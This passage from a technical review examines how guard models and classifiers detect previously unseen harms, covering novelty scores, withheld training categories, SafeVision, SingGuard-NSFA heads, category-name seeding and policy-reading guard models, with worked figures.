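A team can also look for single texts that are unlike anything reviewed so far. If L is the collection of reviewed texts, both harmful and harmless, a simple score is

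$$\text{novelty}(x)=1-\max_{z\in L}\cos(x,z)$$

A text whose closest match has a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.1, and a text unrelated to everything in the collection scores 1.

Most outputs that score as unfamiliar will be harmless, because people constantly raise new subjects. Suppose that 100 of a million outputs are harmful, and that half of the harmful ones but only 1% of the harmless ones look unfamiliar. Reviewers would find 50 harmful outputs among 10,049 unfamiliar ones, or about one in 200. This is 50 times the original rate, but still far too low to justify blocking every unfamiliar output.

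Word overlap between two public collections suggests how common unfamiliar text is. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* compares each test prompt in WildGuardMix with its closest match among the training prompts in ToxicChat. Overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of different words across the two prompts, excluding very common words. It was below 0.3 for 99% of the test prompts, safe and unsafe, so a novelty detector that relied on shared words would flag nearly all of them.

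A new harm can also look familiar. AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when incoming text looks unusual, never retrained on false claims about territorial sovereignty, because their wording was ordinary. Novelty is therefore better suited to choosing what people read next. In Silcock and Löwe's test, choosing the comments least like those already labelled worked best for finding hate speech against groups missing from the seeds.

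### Hiding a category during training

Researchers can imitate a new harm by removing a known one from the training data. In the test from *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* mentioned at the start, the guard model lost all training prompts on four randomly chosen topics. These are its scores on prompts about those topics:

| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without these four |
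|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud and other illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The paper's table labels these figures as F1, but the text describes the 62.2% as accuracy. If all the test prompts on a topic are unsafe, the model missed more than a third of the copyright prompts on either measure, since an F1 of 62.2 means that it caught 45% of them and an accuracy of 62.2% means that it caught 62%.

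Copyright violations may be harder to detect because the wording of a prompt contains few clues. A request for the full text of a novel contains no threatening words, and whether it is a violation depends on who owns the novel. The same guard model also marks the words that make a prompt unsafe. Even with full training, it scored only 47.7 on this task for copyright, compared with at least 67.6 for every other category.

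The remaining data contained material closely related to the other three topics. When the researchers removed disinformation, for example, they kept a separate category for causing material harm through misinformation. The model could also learn about violence from prompts in other categories that use similar language.

Training on a different collection of prompts hurt performance more than hiding most of these topics did. The base version of the guard model had an F1 of 86.9 on WildGuardMix after training on that collection's own prompts, but 75.6 and 66.7 after training on two other collections. A new harm could therefore be harder to detect than the hidden-topic test suggests if it appears in an unfamiliar style or comes from a different group of users.

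#### New categories for an image filter

In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a guard model for images on eight categories they describe as new: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. The model had no further training. It received a written policy for each category and four examples described in words, since harmful images are hard to collect.

The 8-billion-parameter version of SafeVision did about as well as two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, and much better than two specialised guard models. Adding examples improved its performance up to four examples, but further examples made it worse, perhaps because the model relied on them too heavily. More detailed examples in a fixed format also helped. The 2-billion-parameter version tended to sort images into its old categories even when the prompt defined new ones.

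Several of the eight categories were hardly new, because SafeVision's training data already had categories for violence, for disasters and emergencies, and for weapons and substance abuse, the last of which probably included pictures of guns and drugs. Gambling and cults are better tests of whether SafeVision can detect new kinds of harm.

#### Adding a small classifier

*SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a small classifier for each new area of risk. Its guard model protects AI agents, which are language models that can run code and use other software, from threats such as requests to steal passwords. Its categories do not include violence, pornography or other offensive content.

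To add those, Li and colleagues left the guard model unchanged and trained a small classifier, or head, on its activations. A head resembles a linear probe, but it first combines the activations into 64 numbers. The new head scored an F1 of 86.5 on prompts and 87.1 on replies, within a point of the best dedicated model in both tests. The training and test texts both came from an earlier project by many of the same people, so the result may not hold for texts from other sources.

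The training sets were also large, with at least 6,287 harmful texts for each of the guard model's original seven heads. The probes that Tyagi and Heimersheim trained on one to ten examples are better evidence of what a small classifier can do with very few labels.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained heads for agent threats on Meta's Llama Guard 3. Recall on prompts rose from 53% to 94%, and F1 rose from 67.7 to 85.2. These figures imply that precision fell from 95% to about 78%, and that the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from about 2% to 23%. The harmless prompts were meant to resemble harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary traffic should be lower, but it could still be far too high for a rare harm.

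Adding heads takes little computing time. Adding 50,000 slowed the smallest guard model from 45 to 54 milliseconds per text. False alarms are a more serious limit, because the system flags a text if any head does. If each of 100 heads wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts and their errors were independent, the system would flag 9.5% of harmless texts.

#### Was the category new to the model?

Withholding a category from a guard model's training data does not remove what the underlying model has already learned about it. All three guard models are built on models trained on large general collections of text or images. Those collections probably included thousands of descriptions of fraud and violence, so further training mainly has to teach the model which of the things it has learned about count as unsafe.

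SafeVision's results fit this explanation. The general-purpose models had no training as image filters, yet they handled the eight categories about as well as SafeVision did. So the ability probably came mostly from general training, and SafeVision kept it while learning a specialised task. The two specialised guard models that did badly may have lost some of that ability.

A stricter test would use a harm that appeared after the underlying model's training data was collected, and would remove related categories from the guard model's training. The 4chan code words would have been a good case in 2016, because no earlier text used "skypes" as an insult. None of these three experiments did this, so they mainly measure how well a guard model applies what it learned in training to a category for which it was given no labelled examples.

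### A name or a description instead of examples

If the underlying model has already learned about a harm, people may be able to specify it in words. Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets*, using only category names and unlabelled posts.

Their method, a modified version of one called X-Class, is itself a form of seed expansion, with the category name as the only seed. It represents every word by the average of its BERT vectors across the posts, and adds the words closest to the category so far. The category's vector is then a weighted average,

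$$s=\frac{\sum_j s_j/j}{\sum_j 1/j}$$

where s_j is the vector of the j-th word on the list. With three words, the name itself gets 55% of the weight and the others get 27% and 18%. The program stops adding words when a new one would change which words are nearest to the category, a sign that the meaning is drifting. It then sorts the posts by their similarity to the categories and trains a classifier on the ones it has sorted most confidently.

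The table gives F1, averaged over the categories, on two collections. The first has sexist and racist tweets, and the second has posts that attack one of six groups, such as women or Muslims.

| Method | What people supply | Two categories | Six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | Labels for all training posts | 98.0 | 94.6 |
| Modified X-Class | Category names | 96.2 | 76.6 |
| WeSTClass | Three seed words per category | 77.3 | 29.9 |
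| LOTClass | Category names | 63.2 | 27.5 |

Using category names alone came close to the results of full labelling for two categories, but not for six. The table does not show that a name is better than a few seed words, because the methods also differ in other ways. LOTClass also used only names and did worse than the method with seed words.

The test is also easier than finding a new harm, which requires picking out a few harmful posts from a large number of harmless ones. Every post in the test was already known to be hateful, so the program only had to identify which group each one attacked.

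A category name works poorly as a seed when the unlabelled text has little to do with the category. When Jin and colleagues used the tweets from the first collection to learn the six categories of the second, F1 fell from 76.6 to 58.3. "Asian" occurred only four times in those tweets, always in phrases like "Asian women", so the method added off-topic words to that category. Jin and colleagues also had to use "gay" as the name for posts attacking LGBT people, because "LGBT" did not occur in the posts. Masked-word prediction has the same weakness because it needs sentences that contain the plain names.

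#### Guard models that read a policy

Newer guard models can take a full description of the harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy as input alongside the text it judges, so a team can change the policy without retraining the model. IBM's Granite Guardian also accepts user-written criteria. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use written rules only to generate training data, so adding a rule requires retraining.

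A description can cover forms of a harm that the seeds miss. In the earlier example, 60% of scam messages imitated a bank, and a classifier trained on variants of bank messages had a recall of 0.69. Suppose that a guard model given a description ("pretends to be a trusted organisation and asks for secret information") catches 75% of every kind of scam. It would then do better than the classifier. But if bank messages made up 90% of the scams, the classifier's recall would be 0.89, higher than the guard model's. A team with only five examples cannot tell which case it is in.

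A description also works better when the rule has clear exceptions. RedNote's moderators could state in one sentence that posts giving legal advice are allowed, whereas with a case library they would have to relabel every affected case. A team can also describe a harm before anyone has seen an example, but only if someone anticipates it.

Examples work better than written rules when people recognise a harm more easily than they can define it, or when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. A model will not learn from a policy against antisemitism that "skypes" is a code word, but it might learn this from a few posts that use it. In Mazzoni and Failla's test on Facebook's hate-speech rules, the model Jev did much better with only similar labelled posts than with only the written rules. Those posts came from a large labelled collection, which a team facing a new harm would not have. When the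 retrieved posts often included none from the right category, as in the test with many Reddit communities, Jev needed the written rules as well.

A model can take a policy as input and still fail to follow it, as the smaller version of SafeVision showed. A team can test for this with little effort by writing a policy for a harmless invented category, such as texts that recommend a particular breakfast, and checking whether the model flags the texts that fit. The team should also measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, since a broad description can cover a lot of legitimate text.

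It makes sense for a team with five examples of a new harm to also write a description of it, and to give both to a guard model that takes a written policy as input. Reviewers can then check the texts the model flags. The confirmed examples that least resemble the original five are especially valuable as new seeds.
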